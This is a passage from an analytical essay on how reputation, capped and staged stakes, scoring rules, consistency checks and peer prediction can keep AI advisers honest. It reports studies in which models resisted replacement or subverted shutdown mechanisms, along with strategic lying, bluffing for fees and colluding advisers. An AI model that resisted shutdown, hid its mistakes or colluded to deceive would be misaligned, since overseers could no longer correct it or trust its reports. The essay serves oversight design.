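The gain from lying also grows with the number of copies, so near-certain discovery is not enough to deter it. Deterrence also depends on whether one exposure loses the adviser all its clients. Suppose each client's future business is worth $450,000. A lone adviser with one client runs a 0.001 chance of losing that $450,000, so it will tell any lie that gains it more than $450. If 10,000 copies share one reputation, exposure costs $4.5 billion, and lying to every client pays only if each lie gains more than about $450,000, a thousand times the lone adviser's threshold.

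When the temptation is above that level, lying to every client can pay even if a single lie doesn't. If each lie gains $1 million, a single lie has an expected cost of $4.5 million, but lying to all 10,000 clients gains $10 billion and costs at most $4.5 billion. An adviser that chose one policy for all its copies would lie to everyone, and years of honest answers to individual clients would give no warning of it.

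None of this helps if nobody can discover the lie. If the chance of exposure is zero for one copy, it is still zero for 10,000 copies (1 − 1¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0). The same problem can arise when the average chance is 0.001. For example, there may be one chance in a thousand that engineers will ever develop a test for this type of hidden fault. The test would expose all the lies at once, and without it none would be exposed. The total chance of exposure is still 0.001 however many copies lie, so the adviser lies for any gain above $450 per client, just as a single copy would.

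The argument also applies only to lies that a model has reason to repeat. If a model told thousands of dam owners that their dams were sound, clients who compared records could notice that its errors were all in the convenient direction. They couldn't make that comparison for a lie that served its purpose after being told once.

### Whether models weigh the future

These arguments assume an adviser that cares what happens to it later. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how AI models value the future by offering them hypothetical choices between $1,000 immediately and various amounts after 1 to 60 months. For larger models, a hyperbolic curve fitted the answers better, as it does for people. On such a curve, the value of a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the models place considerable weight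 on the future, but the shape of the curve doesn't show how patient they are. The main analysis also left out models whose answers were inconsistent.

Other measurements conflict on whether models are more patient than people. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates between one eighth and one third of the human rate. At that human rate, $100 in a month is worth about $72 today, and at one third of it, about $89. Step-by-step reasoning made a small model less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of its models showed no consistent discounting.

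A model's choices between sooner and later payments may not reflect its own preferences. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller sums sooner, then wrote that it had no use for money and had estimated what a typical person would choose. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but this explanation is hard to rule out when the model never receives the money.

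A better test is whether models take the future into account when the task requires it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, for a purpose with a deadline one to five years away. Only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, depending on the order of the options. Leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases. So the leading models can reason about consequences over time, which a strategic adviser would need to do.

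The model in the Confidence Game also took the future into account when its instructions told it to. Its bluffing on hard tasks rose by 12 percentage points once the current fee mattered enough to justify risking the next one. Patience should have made no difference where a failure couldn't reduce the user's trust, but bluffing rose there too, by 16 points at the same threshold. The model apparently treated its reputation as more fragile than it was.

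Experiments on replacement come closer to showing what models value without such instructions. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model whether an organisation should replace its current software. The model is given the role of the current system in some trials and of the proposed replacement in others. Most models resisted replacement when they were the current system and favoured it when they were the candidate. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a Palisade Research finding that some models subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In one case, this happened 97 percent of the time despite instructions not to interfere.

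A model that avoids shutdown to finish a task doesn't necessarily value its own survival. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly notes that a preference for staying on in its benchmark doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive. For reputation to work, the model would have to want people to keep trusting its advice, and none of these experiments tests for that.

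### Promises to retired models

Some developers now treat a model's possible concern about its future as a safety issue. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model that didn't share its values. Claude strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the scenario left no other option. In November 2025 the company promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retirement and record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them.

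Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying users and, after the model asked for a way to share its reflections, gave it a newsletter. Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for every model.

These measures may reduce a model's motive for desperate action, because retirement no longer means deletion. They give the model little reason to protect its reputation, since Anthropic preserves the weights whether or not the model was honest. To create the continuation value in the honesty condition, a developer would have to offer something the model wanted and withdraw it if the model deceived anyone. The model would also have to believe the promise. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays the concern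 that the pledge ends with the company, which could tie the models' fortunes to Anthropic's.

In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström objects to preserving weights as a way of preventing dangerous resistance to shutdown. Häggström argues that developers should not have built an AI system if they have to choose a policy to avoid provoking it. Preservation could also be dangerous if a model turned out to be unexpectedly good at, say, making biological weapons, because someone might steal the weights.

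### Whether to give an AI a future to lose

The best argument for giving an AI adviser a future it values is that concern for its reputation can keep it truthful even if training has failed to make it honest. The developer doesn't need to know all its aims, only that it wants something that depends on trust. If a strategic adviser has a continuation value of zero, any gain from lying is enough to tempt it. An adviser with good prospects also has more reason to wait than to gamble on a drastic act. Developers can probably train an adviser to care about its future. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that models trained to regard their continued operation as valuable went on to argue against shutdown in new scenarios.

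That result also supports the other side, because an adviser with a future to lose has a reason to resist correction. Suppose an adviser values its future at 9 and discovers an honest mistake in last week's report. If it admits the mistake, there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will replace it, an expected loss of 4.5. If it says nothing, there is a 10 percent chance that someone will find the mistake and replace it, an expected loss of only 0.9, so it says nothing. To make admission worthwhile, the developer would have to replace fewer than 10 percent of advisers that admit such mistakes, which would leave many faulty ones in service. An adviser indifferent to its future would not have this reason to hide the mistake.

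*Existential Indifference* argues that an aligned superintelligence must be indifferent to its own continuation, and predicts that such a system would neither resist shutdown nor favour itself over a replacement. This indifference would remove one motive for deception but leave others. An indifferent adviser could still call the dam sound because its training had rewarded convenient answers. It could also resist shutdown if it cared enough about finishing a task, so preventing resistance would require indifference to more than survival.

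For claims like the one about the dam, the case for an adviser that is indifferent to its own future seems stronger. Concern for reputation does least to keep an adviser honest when a false claim is unlikely to be detected, while an adviser that values its future may resist correction on any question. The case for indifference is weaker for claims that have a fair chance of being exposed within the adviser's working life, provided the developer can penalize admitted mistakes much less than hidden ones.

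Kreps's short-lived sellers suggest a compromise: an AI adviser could care about the reputation of its model family but not about its own survival. It could then accept replacement and still have a reason not to damage the trust its successors would inherit. But it might also try to control its successors' values, for example by resisting the retraining of the next version. Claude Opus 4 objected most to successors with different values, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to have their own values changed.

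## Setting stakes in stages and capping them

The water company can limit how much it risks on any one answer, whether or not its adviser cares about the future. It can calculate that limit from the honesty condition.

### A cap on one decision

A strategic adviser resists a temptation g only up to dδv/(1−δ), the future business it expects to lose by lying. The temptation usually grows with the decision. If a lie gains the adviser k dollars for every dollar of stakes s, then g = ks, and a single decision is safe only when

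s ≤ dδv / (k(1−δ))

In the earlier example, the developer made $50,000 a year from the company and stood to gain $100,000 from a lie that put $200 million at risk. That makes k 0.0005, and the cap is:

| Detection probability d | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $900 million | $9.9 billion |
| 0.1 | $10 million | $90 million | $990 million |
| 0.01 | $1 million | $9 million | $99 million |
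| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With d at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, the dam is more than twice as large as the cap allows. But the result depends heavily on k, which the company knows least about. The value used for k, 0.0005, includes only the developer's share of the savings. If the adviser were Sobel's enemy, who gains whatever the principal loses, k would be 1 and the cap would fall from $90 million to $45,000.

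The company can estimate the four quantities as follows.

1. **k:** Add up what the adviser and its developer would gain if the company acted on a false answer, and divide by the stakes. If the adviser's aims are unknown, use 1.
2. **d:** Slip known errors into similar reports and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 3 of 20, use 0.04 rather than 0.15, since a true rate of 0.04 would still produce three or more catches about one time in twenty. An able adviser will hide its lies better than the staff hide test errors, so even this may be too high. Without any test, use 0.
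3. **δ:** Multiply the adviser's patience by the chance that it will still have the company's business next year. If that is unknown, use 0.5, and if a replacement is due before a lie could come out, use 0. If a lie would take years to surface, lower the cap further.
4. **v:** Count yearly profit, not revenue, and only from work that the company really would take away. If nothing but an AI system's own concern for its future could restrain it, use 0, because it may have no such concern.

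These defaults are judgements, not measurements, and several of them set the cap to zero. The company can still take advice from an adviser whose cap is zero, but the adviser's fear of exposure gives it no protection, so it has to choose the stakes by how likely the advice is to be wrong. When the board could learn nothing about honesty from the twenty answers, a "yes" left a 17.6 percent chance of collapse. At those odds, saving $10 million by leaving the dam alone makes sense only if a collapse would cost less than about $57 million.

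### When higher stakes make trust more valuable

The formula treats v as fixed, which is right if the developer charges a flat fee. But advisers often earn more from clients who trust them with more. Suppose the developer earns 5 cents a year for each dollar that the company stakes on its advice, and could gain 60 cents per dollar from a single lie. If δ is 0.9 and every lie comes out, then:

| Yearly stakes | Gain from one lie | Future earnings lost |
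|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| $1 million | $600,000 | $450,000 |

Lying is the better choice at both levels, so cutting all the stakes by the same proportion doesn't help. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a relationship of this kind, in which a principal sets the stakes each period and an agent either cooperates with her or betrays her. Every payoff is proportional to the stakes, so the stakes cancel out of the condition for lasting cooperation. With constant stakes and a δ of 0.9, the agent will cooperate only if one betrayal is worth no more than ten periods of cooperation.

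Reducing the stakes of one decision helps deter lying if later stakes stay large. In the example, the developer would gain $420,000 by lying about a $700,000 decision but lose $450,000 if later stakes stayed at $1 million a year. The limit for that one decision is $750,000, three quarters of the usual amount. The company can't apply this limit to every decision, because its usual stakes would then fall to $750,000, which would lower the limit to $562,500, and so on towards zero.

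It could instead pay a flat fee, or split the year's million dollars into ten decisions of $100,000. With the split, an adviser would gain $60,000 from one lie and still lose about $450,000. Splitting works only if staff check each answer before they act on the next. An adviser that can lie on all ten before anyone notices gains $600,000.

### Starting small

A principal can also vary the stakes over time. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who jointly set the stakes, neither knowing whether the other is trustworthy. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) shows that two trustworthy partners can cooperate, however pessimistic they are at first, if they start with low stakes and let the stakes grow. Hua and Watson extend this to a principal who sets the stakes alone and faces many types of agent, some with more to gain from betrayal than others.

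Under the right plan, a good agent in their model cooperates forever, and a bad one eventually betrays. Suppose the current stakes are 100. An agent who cooperates earns 100 this period, and a particular bad agent could earn twenty times that by betraying. If he waits a period, he earns 100 now and betrays at the next stakes, but he discounts that later payoff by a factor of 0.9.

| Next period's stakes | Value of betraying now | Value of waiting one period |
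|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| 105.6 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 120 | 2,000 | 2,260 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 3,700 |

He reveals himself now only if the stakes are about to grow by less than 5.6 percent. An agent who could earn twelve times the stakes does so only if they are about to grow by less than 1.9 percent. The greediest agents therefore betray first, and the principal has to raise the stakes more and more slowly to expose the others.

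If the water company raised the stakes by 5.6 percent a month, it would need about fifteen years to get from a $10,000 pump question to a $200 million dam. If it doubled the stakes each month, neither of these agents would betray it until the doubling stopped.

A slow plan also works only if the principal is patient enough to stick to it. Hua and Watson construct one equilibrium in which every bad agent betrays in the first period, because the stakes will rise too slowly for waiting to be worthwhile. But once the agent had cooperated, the principal would know he was good and want to jump to full stakes. A bad agent who foresaw this would cooperate once and then betray. The same numbers also allow an equilibrium in which no bad agent betrays until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30. A principal who loses more from a betrayal than even the greediest agent gains would prefer the first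 equilibrium, and the company is in that position with the dam.

Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that the principal would never want to change midway. They prove that all such plans converge to one as periods become very short. Their equations imply that the first stake, as a share of the maximum, is q^(1+L), where q is the initial probability that the agent is good. L is the principal's loss from a betrayal at full stakes divided by what lasting cooperation at full stakes is worth to her.

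| Chance that the agent is good | L = 0.1 | L = 1 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 81% | 53% |
| 50% | 47% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 17% | 4% | 0.006% |

A principal who thinks an agent is as likely to be good as bad, and who could lose five times what the relationship is worth, should start at less than a fiftieth of full stakes. If she can choose only full stakes or none, and good agents are rare enough, she can't trust anyone.

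Some evidence suggests that people use low early stakes this way. Hua and Watson cite a laboratory study by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2019), in which people who knew little about each other's motives could build trust when they had the option to start small. They also point out that venture capitalists fund start-ups in stages, which fits the model, although investors have other reasons to do this.

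### Low stakes that keep people talking

Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, apply the idea to cheap talk, but in their model the party under suspicion receives the advice rather than gives it. For example, a manufacturer that knows the state of demand recommends a price to a retailer that may secretly prefer a higher one. If the retailer departs from the recommendation, it reveals its bias, and the manufacturer tells it nothing useful afterwards.

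With two periods, the manufacturer does best to leave a share 4b²/(1+4b²) of the total stakes for the second, where b is the retailer's bias relative to the gap between the right prices for high and low demand. At that share, a biased retailer gives up as much by following the current recommendation as it would lose by getting no information later. The first period gets 20 percent of the stakes if b is 1 and 6 percent if b is 2. A larger conflict of interest therefore requires starting with smaller stakes and raising them faster.

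This doesn't expose every biased retailer. Suppose b is 1 and the manufacturer initially thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the retailer is biased. A biased retailer reveals itself in the first period 57 percent of the time. If the retailer follows the recommendation, the manufacturer still thinks there is a 50 percent chance of bias, and 80 percent of the stakes depend on the last decision, when a biased retailer will serve its own interests. The manufacturer accepts this because exposing the retailer would end communication that benefits both.

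The water company, by contrast, can find another adviser for its pumps, so it would much rather expose a dishonest one at that stage than keep consulting them until the dam comes up.

### Where staging fails

In all these models, the principal finds out about a betrayal before she sets the next stakes. Suppose the company tries to work up to its large dam by asking about nine smaller ones, each with more at stake than the last. The adviser calls all nine sound, but nobody can check any of them for years, so his answers give the board no reason to change what it believed at the start. Nine checkable questions would be better, but an adviser patient enough to wait until the large dam to lie would still pass them all.

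Some decisions also can't be tried on a small scale. The board can't strengthen just a tenth of the dam, but it may be able to limit the possible loss at first by keeping the reservoir half full. If that reduced the damage from a collapse to $50 million, the loss would be below the $57 million limit calculated earlier, ignoring the value of the lost water. A dam that holds half a reservoir for five years may still fail with a full one, so this stage wouldn't show that the next is safe.

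A series of decisions can also exceed the cap together when none does so alone. Suppose each lie gains the developer $30,000 and has an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, and the developer loses $450,000 of future business if any are discovered. A single lie has an expected cost of $45,000, so the developer resists. Ten lies told before any can be discovered gain $300,000. They have a 65 percent chance of at least one discovery, for an expected cost of about $293,000, so lying is profitable. A cautious company would apply the cap to the combined stakes of all the answers it has acted on but not yet verified.

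A single client can't cap the total stakes for a model that advises thousands of others. If 10,000 clients each limit their stakes to $1 million and the copies all make the same false claim, the total loss is $10 billion. Only the developer, or a regulator with access to its records, can see the total stakes and limit them. Copies also provide less evidence than they seem to, because 10,000 copies that pass a low-stakes stage provide no more evidence than one would about a shared fault that appears only at high stakes.

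### How AI systems are given more autonomy

Developers and governments already plan to extend AI systems' autonomy in steps. Anthropic's January 2026 statement of how Claude should behave describes a system in which "AI agency is incrementally expanded the more trust is established." Anthropic says there that trust usually depends on insight into intentions and abilities, through direct checks, a track record or both, and accepts that people can't yet verify whether an AI's values are good enough. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, covers AI systems that take actions themselves. In a summary, the directorate advises organisations to deploy these systems incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks.

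Three cases show what this can mean in practice. In a Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. California regulates driverless vehicles through a system of permits. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, decide for themselves how much to let it do.

| What gains autonomy | Steps | Evidence gathered along the way | Conduct the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription system | Doctors authorise every renewal, then review a sample | Doctors' agreement and reports of harm | Checkable, if the patient's information is complete |
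| Driverless vehicle | Safety driver, then no driver, then commercial service | Test miles and a written safety case | Checkable for common failures, mostly argument for rare ones |
| Programming agent | User approves each action, then lets it run | The user's own experience | Checkable: faults that the user notices |

The Utah pilot both stages and limits the stakes. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* covers only renewals of 30 to 90 days and excludes controlled drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the system recommended. With a second reviewer, the figure rose to 97 percent. But the doctors worked for Doctronic, and the second figure measures whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI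 had gathered. If the system had failed to ask about a symptom, it and the doctors could have missed the same danger. The state has begun an independent review after its medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension.

In the pilot's second phase, Doctronic will sample 10 percent of cases. (Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the steps differently, with doctors reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.) For a fault that only a reviewing doctor would notice, sampling reduces d from as much as 1 to at most 0.1, so the cap falls by 90 percent just as the system gains authority. This matters less if the system's errors are honest mistakes, because a 10 percent sample can still show how common they are.

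California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* requires 50,000 miles of testing for a light vehicle in each of two phases, and 500,000 for a heavy one. If a light vehicle drove all 100,000 miles without a crash, that would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only crash rates above one in about 33,000 miles. The written safety case has to cover rarer crashes. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that manufacturers also need a modified permit when they make certain changes. A similar rule for AI advisers would stop a new model from automatically receiving the stakes its predecessor had earned.

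Claude Code has no such fixed thresholds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns instead of 5, so they had partly replaced approval with monitoring, which works only for problems they can recognise in time.

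In Anthropic's wider data on agents, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. But if faults in complex work are also harder to detect, capping the stakes would require more human involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones. About 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, or roughly 8,000 in a sample of almost a million, and no later stage can undo the damage from an irreversible action.

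In a passage quoted by ASIS International, the cyber agencies say that the combined risks become harder to "predict, observe, and contain" as organisations give agents more authority. Because detection may also get harder, an organisation that raises the stakes after each success has to estimate d again at every step. If it keeps using the figure from the easy tasks, it will set the cap too high.

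## Tying uncheckable claims to checkable consequences

A cap limits the damage from a false answer but doesn't help anyone recognise one. The water company's board can't look inside the dam's core before it votes. But a sound core and an eroding one would behave differently over the next few weeks, and staff can observe some of the differences. If the company turns the adviser's claim into predictions about what staff will observe, a false claim will tend to produce wrong predictions.

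### Scoring the consequences of a claim

1. Write down the claim and what would be the case if it were false.
2. List things that staff could observe soon and that are more likely in one case than in the other.
3. Get the probability of each observation in each case from somebody other than the adviser.
4. Record the adviser's probability that the claim is true, and work out what it implies for each observation.
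5. Score those implied forecasts when the results come in.

The score should come from a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A common one is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

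Suppose the adviser believes the core has a 50 percent chance of being sound but reports 90 percent. The company chooses to watch whether seepage stays low through the next heavy rain. The probability that it does is 0.8 if the core is sound and 0.3 if it is eroding. The report then implies a forecast of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, while the adviser's real belief implies 0.55.

| | Chance, on the adviser's real belief | Score for an honest report (0.55) | Score for the exaggerated report (0.75) |
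|---|---|---|---|
| Seepage stays low | 55% | 0.2025 | 0.0625 |
| Seepage rises | 45% | 0.3025 | 0.5625 |
| Expected score | | 0.2475 | 0.2875 |

The exaggeration costs the adviser 0.04 on average. In general,

expected penalty = (reported belief − real belief)² × (probability of the event if the claim is true − probability if it is false)²

The penalty falls to 0.0016 if the two conditional probabilities differ by only 0.1, and to zero if they are equal. Because the penalty depends so heavily on the event, the company shouldn't let the adviser choose it.

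Even the penalty of 0.04 is hard to detect. On a single event, the exaggerating adviser scores better than an honest one 55 percent of the time. The company would need about 70 independent events before exaggeration scored worse than honesty 95 percent of the time, or about 1,700 if the conditional probabilities differed by 0.1. Weekly seepage readings from one dam aren't independent, so it would need more of them.

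It is also hard to make the penalty large enough to deter a lie. In the earlier example, the developer gained $100,000 if the company believed the dam was sound. To outweigh that gain with one forecast, the company would have to charge the developer $2.5 million per point of Brier score, or $62.5 million with the weaker event, while the developer makes only $50,000 a year from the contract. Scoring therefore works better for claims with many consequences, or for an adviser that makes many similar claims, than for a single answer about one dam.

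### Who supplies the conditional probabilities

An adviser that also supplies the conditional probabilities can escape the penalty. It reports a 90 percent chance that the core is sound, but puts the chance of low seepage from a sound core at about 0.58 instead of 0.8. The implied forecast is then 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.55, which is what it actually expects. By misstating how sound dams behave, the adviser scores as well as an honest one, and the board still believes that the core is probably sound.

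The company could get these probabilities from past cases. Suppose that among the 200 old dams whose owners have drilled into the core, seepage had stayed low at 96 of the 120 sound ones and 24 of the 80 weak ones. The estimated probability of low seepage is then 0.8 for a sound dam and 0.3 for a weak one, with margins of error of about 7 and 10 percentage points. Engineers could also build small test embankments with known faults, or estimate the probabilities without knowing what the adviser has claimed. The adviser could supply the probabilities itself if it had to commit to them before learning which dam they would apply to, though a strategic adviser might guess which one.

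If the conditional probabilities are reliable, the company can ask only for a forecast of the seepage and use it to calculate the implied belief about the core. A forecast of 0.55, for example, implies a 50 percent belief that the core is sound. But this calculation magnifies errors when the event is a weak test. If the conditional probabilities differ by 0.1, an error of 0.02 in the forecast changes the implied belief by 20 percentage points.

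All of these sources provide the least evidence about new kinds of claim, because there are no earlier examples to check.

### Checking answers against one another

A principal can also look for contradictions among answers that it can't check individually. If the adviser gives the dam a 95 percent chance of lasting thirty years and a 90 percent chance of lasting ten, at least one figure must be wrong, because a dam that lasts thirty years has also lasted ten.

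In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turn this into a general method. They ask a model questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then count the violations. They tested the method on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Nobody can say exactly how good a difficult position is, but any beginner can see that some pairs of positions must be equally good.

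| Two positions that should have the same rating | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board without pawns, before and after rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Before and after the move Leela recommends | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | Under 0.01% |
| A position and the same one with the colours swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0% |

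Large contradictions were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela's recommended move cut its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68 percent to zero. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many contradictions when they searched for positions that would cause them as when they sampled positions at random. A company testing an adviser should therefore look for difficult combinations of questions and not just repeat ordinary ones.

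Leela has no incentive to misreport a chess position, so a contradiction between two answers is evidence of a mistake rather than dishonesty. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong.

A later paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), measures a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. Suppose an adviser gives a 60 percent chance that the dam is sound and a 60 percent chance that it is weak. A trader could sell the adviser two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the dam is sound and the other paying $1 if it is weak. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 either way, for a certain profit of 20 cents. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with fewer contradictions of this kind also tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known. Consistency can therefore give some evidence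 of accuracy before the outcomes are known, at least for forecasters that are trying to be accurate.

A strategic adviser can pass every such test by answering as though the core were sound, so that its answers about the dam's lifespan, the right insurance premium and the next inspection all agree. But to stay consistent, it must also lie about seepage, where staff can catch it. The loophole described earlier also becomes riskier, because if the adviser gives low seepage a probability of 0.58 at this dam but 0.8 at sound dams of the same design, the company can ask why. Consistency checks are most useful when at least some of the related questions are checkable. Asking the same uncheckable question in ten wordings mostly tests whether the adviser is careful.

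### Rationing the convenient answer

An adviser that gains whenever it reports that a dam is sound will report that every dam is sound if it can. A principal who asks many similar questions can prevent this by fixing how often the adviser may give each answer. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) analyse such quotas in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*.

Suppose the company also owns twenty small dams, and surveys elsewhere have found that 30 percent of such dams are weak. The company therefore requires the adviser to call exactly six of them weak. If the adviser earns $1,000 for each dam it calls sound, it will earn $14,000 whichever six it names, so even a slight preference for accuracy will lead it to name the six it thinks are weakest.

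The quota makes an honest adviser misreport a little, because the true number of weak dams isn't always six. With twenty dams, that number differs from six by 1.6 on average. With 1,000 dams, the average difference from the expected 300 is about 12, or 1.2 percent of the total. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the loss from such quotas shrinks towards zero as the number of similar, independent decisions grows. Their proof assumes that the company knows the true frequencies from some other source.

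The method fails when one lie is worth much more than the others. If the company adds its large dam to the list, and a "sound" answer on that dam earns the developer $100,000, a strategic adviser will call it sound and use its "weak" answers on small dams. The adviser would then meet the quota while still telling the most valuable lie. A separate quota for large dams doesn't help a company that has only one.

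Quotas may be better suited to routine work. In the Confidence Game, a strategic adviser bluffed on hard tasks to earn its fee. If the user allowed high-confidence reports on only half of a long series of tasks, an able adviser would have enough easy tasks to fill that quota and no reason to bluff on a hard one.

### Comparing advisers that cannot be checked

If several advisers answer the same question, the company can score each against the others. *Peer prediction* rewards an answer for how much it improves a prediction of another adviser's answer. Rewarding agreement alone would be a mistake, since all the advisers could say "sound" every time.

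*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the later probability minus the logarithm of the earlier one, so nobody needs to know the right answer to compute it.

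Suppose half of all dams like this one are weak, and two advisers who study the evidence independently are each right 80 percent of the time. If both are honest, they agree 68 percent of the time. An adviser therefore scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 when the other agrees with it and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 when the other disagrees. While the other adviser is honest, it can expect these scores:

| What the adviser reports | How often the two agree | Expected score |
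|---|---|---|
| What it believes | 68% | 0.07 |
| Always "sound" | 50% | −0.07 |
| The opposite of what it believes | 32% | −0.21 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium under their scheme, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The basic proof assumes everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. They also show that a large and varied enough group can make up for differences in those beliefs.

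They also tested the scheme by training a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then training it further on pairs of answers that peer prediction had ranked. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the expert had only about a sixtieth as many parameters. In a separate test of evaluation, a model that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times as large. The models are now old, and the deceptive ones lied because the researchers had told or trained them to. A model with its own reasons to deceive could choose its lies more carefully.

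Collusion is the main weakness, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover it. Advisers can produce the same effect without conspiring. Suppose both have learned to report how the inspection records would look to an ordinary engineer, and the records look fine at half of all dams. They agree every time, so each scores 0.31 on every question instead of 0.07 on average. Once the expert has learned to expect the agreement, each scores ln(1/0.5) = 0.69. Training with this reward would favour the human simulator over the adviser that reports what it knows. Two models from the same developer are especially likely to share such a habit.

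The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30 of 100 engineers call a dam weak and 70 call it sound, but everyone predicted that only 15 would call it weak. "Weak" scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, and "sound" scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. An engineer who has noticed something most others missed can therefore score well by reporting it, even though the majority disagrees.

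*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses this score as a training reward to make language models less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. According to its appendix, Prelec's incentive for honesty weakens when people already know how common each answer is, and when they give the same answer for different reasons. The appendix also describes a group in which everyone gives the same answer but still predicts that some will answer differently. If all 100 respondents said "sound" after predicting that 85 would, each would score ln(1/0.85) = 0.16, so the method would reward the uniform flattery it was meant to remove.

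The company should also be careful about letting advisers see one another's answers. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) models forecasters who want to appear capable and may receive new evidence after their first report. A forecaster who learns that a colleague agreed with her may stick to her first forecast and leave out the new evidence. The best disclosure rule in the model reveals some agreements and no disagreements before the final reports. In one illustrative case, it produces only about three more correct decisions per thousand than full disclosure, and under different assumptions about how harmful errors are, it is sometimes better to reveal nothing. For a company with two advisers, the simplest precaution is to collect both final answers before showing either.

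### Asking whether anyone could know

The inspection records may not contain enough information to tell whether the dam is sound. An honest adviser would then say "I don't know", but one that wants to look competent may guess. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, ask what a client has to check to get the adviser to admit not knowing.

In their model, a competent expert knows the answer if the question is answerable, and otherwise recognises that it isn't. An incompetent expert can't answer the question or tell whether anyone could. Both care mostly about looking competent. Suppose the client thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her expert is competent and a 30 percent chance that the question is answerable. One of the two possible answers is 70 percent likely to be right. If she expects honest reports, an expert who doesn't know the answer faces these prospects:

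| What the client checks afterwards | Expert without an answer | Expected belief in competence after "I don't know" | After a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the answer was right | Competent or incompetent | 41% | 82% |
| Only whether the question was answerable | Competent | 50% | 0% |
| Only whether the question was answerable | Incompetent | 35% | 30% |

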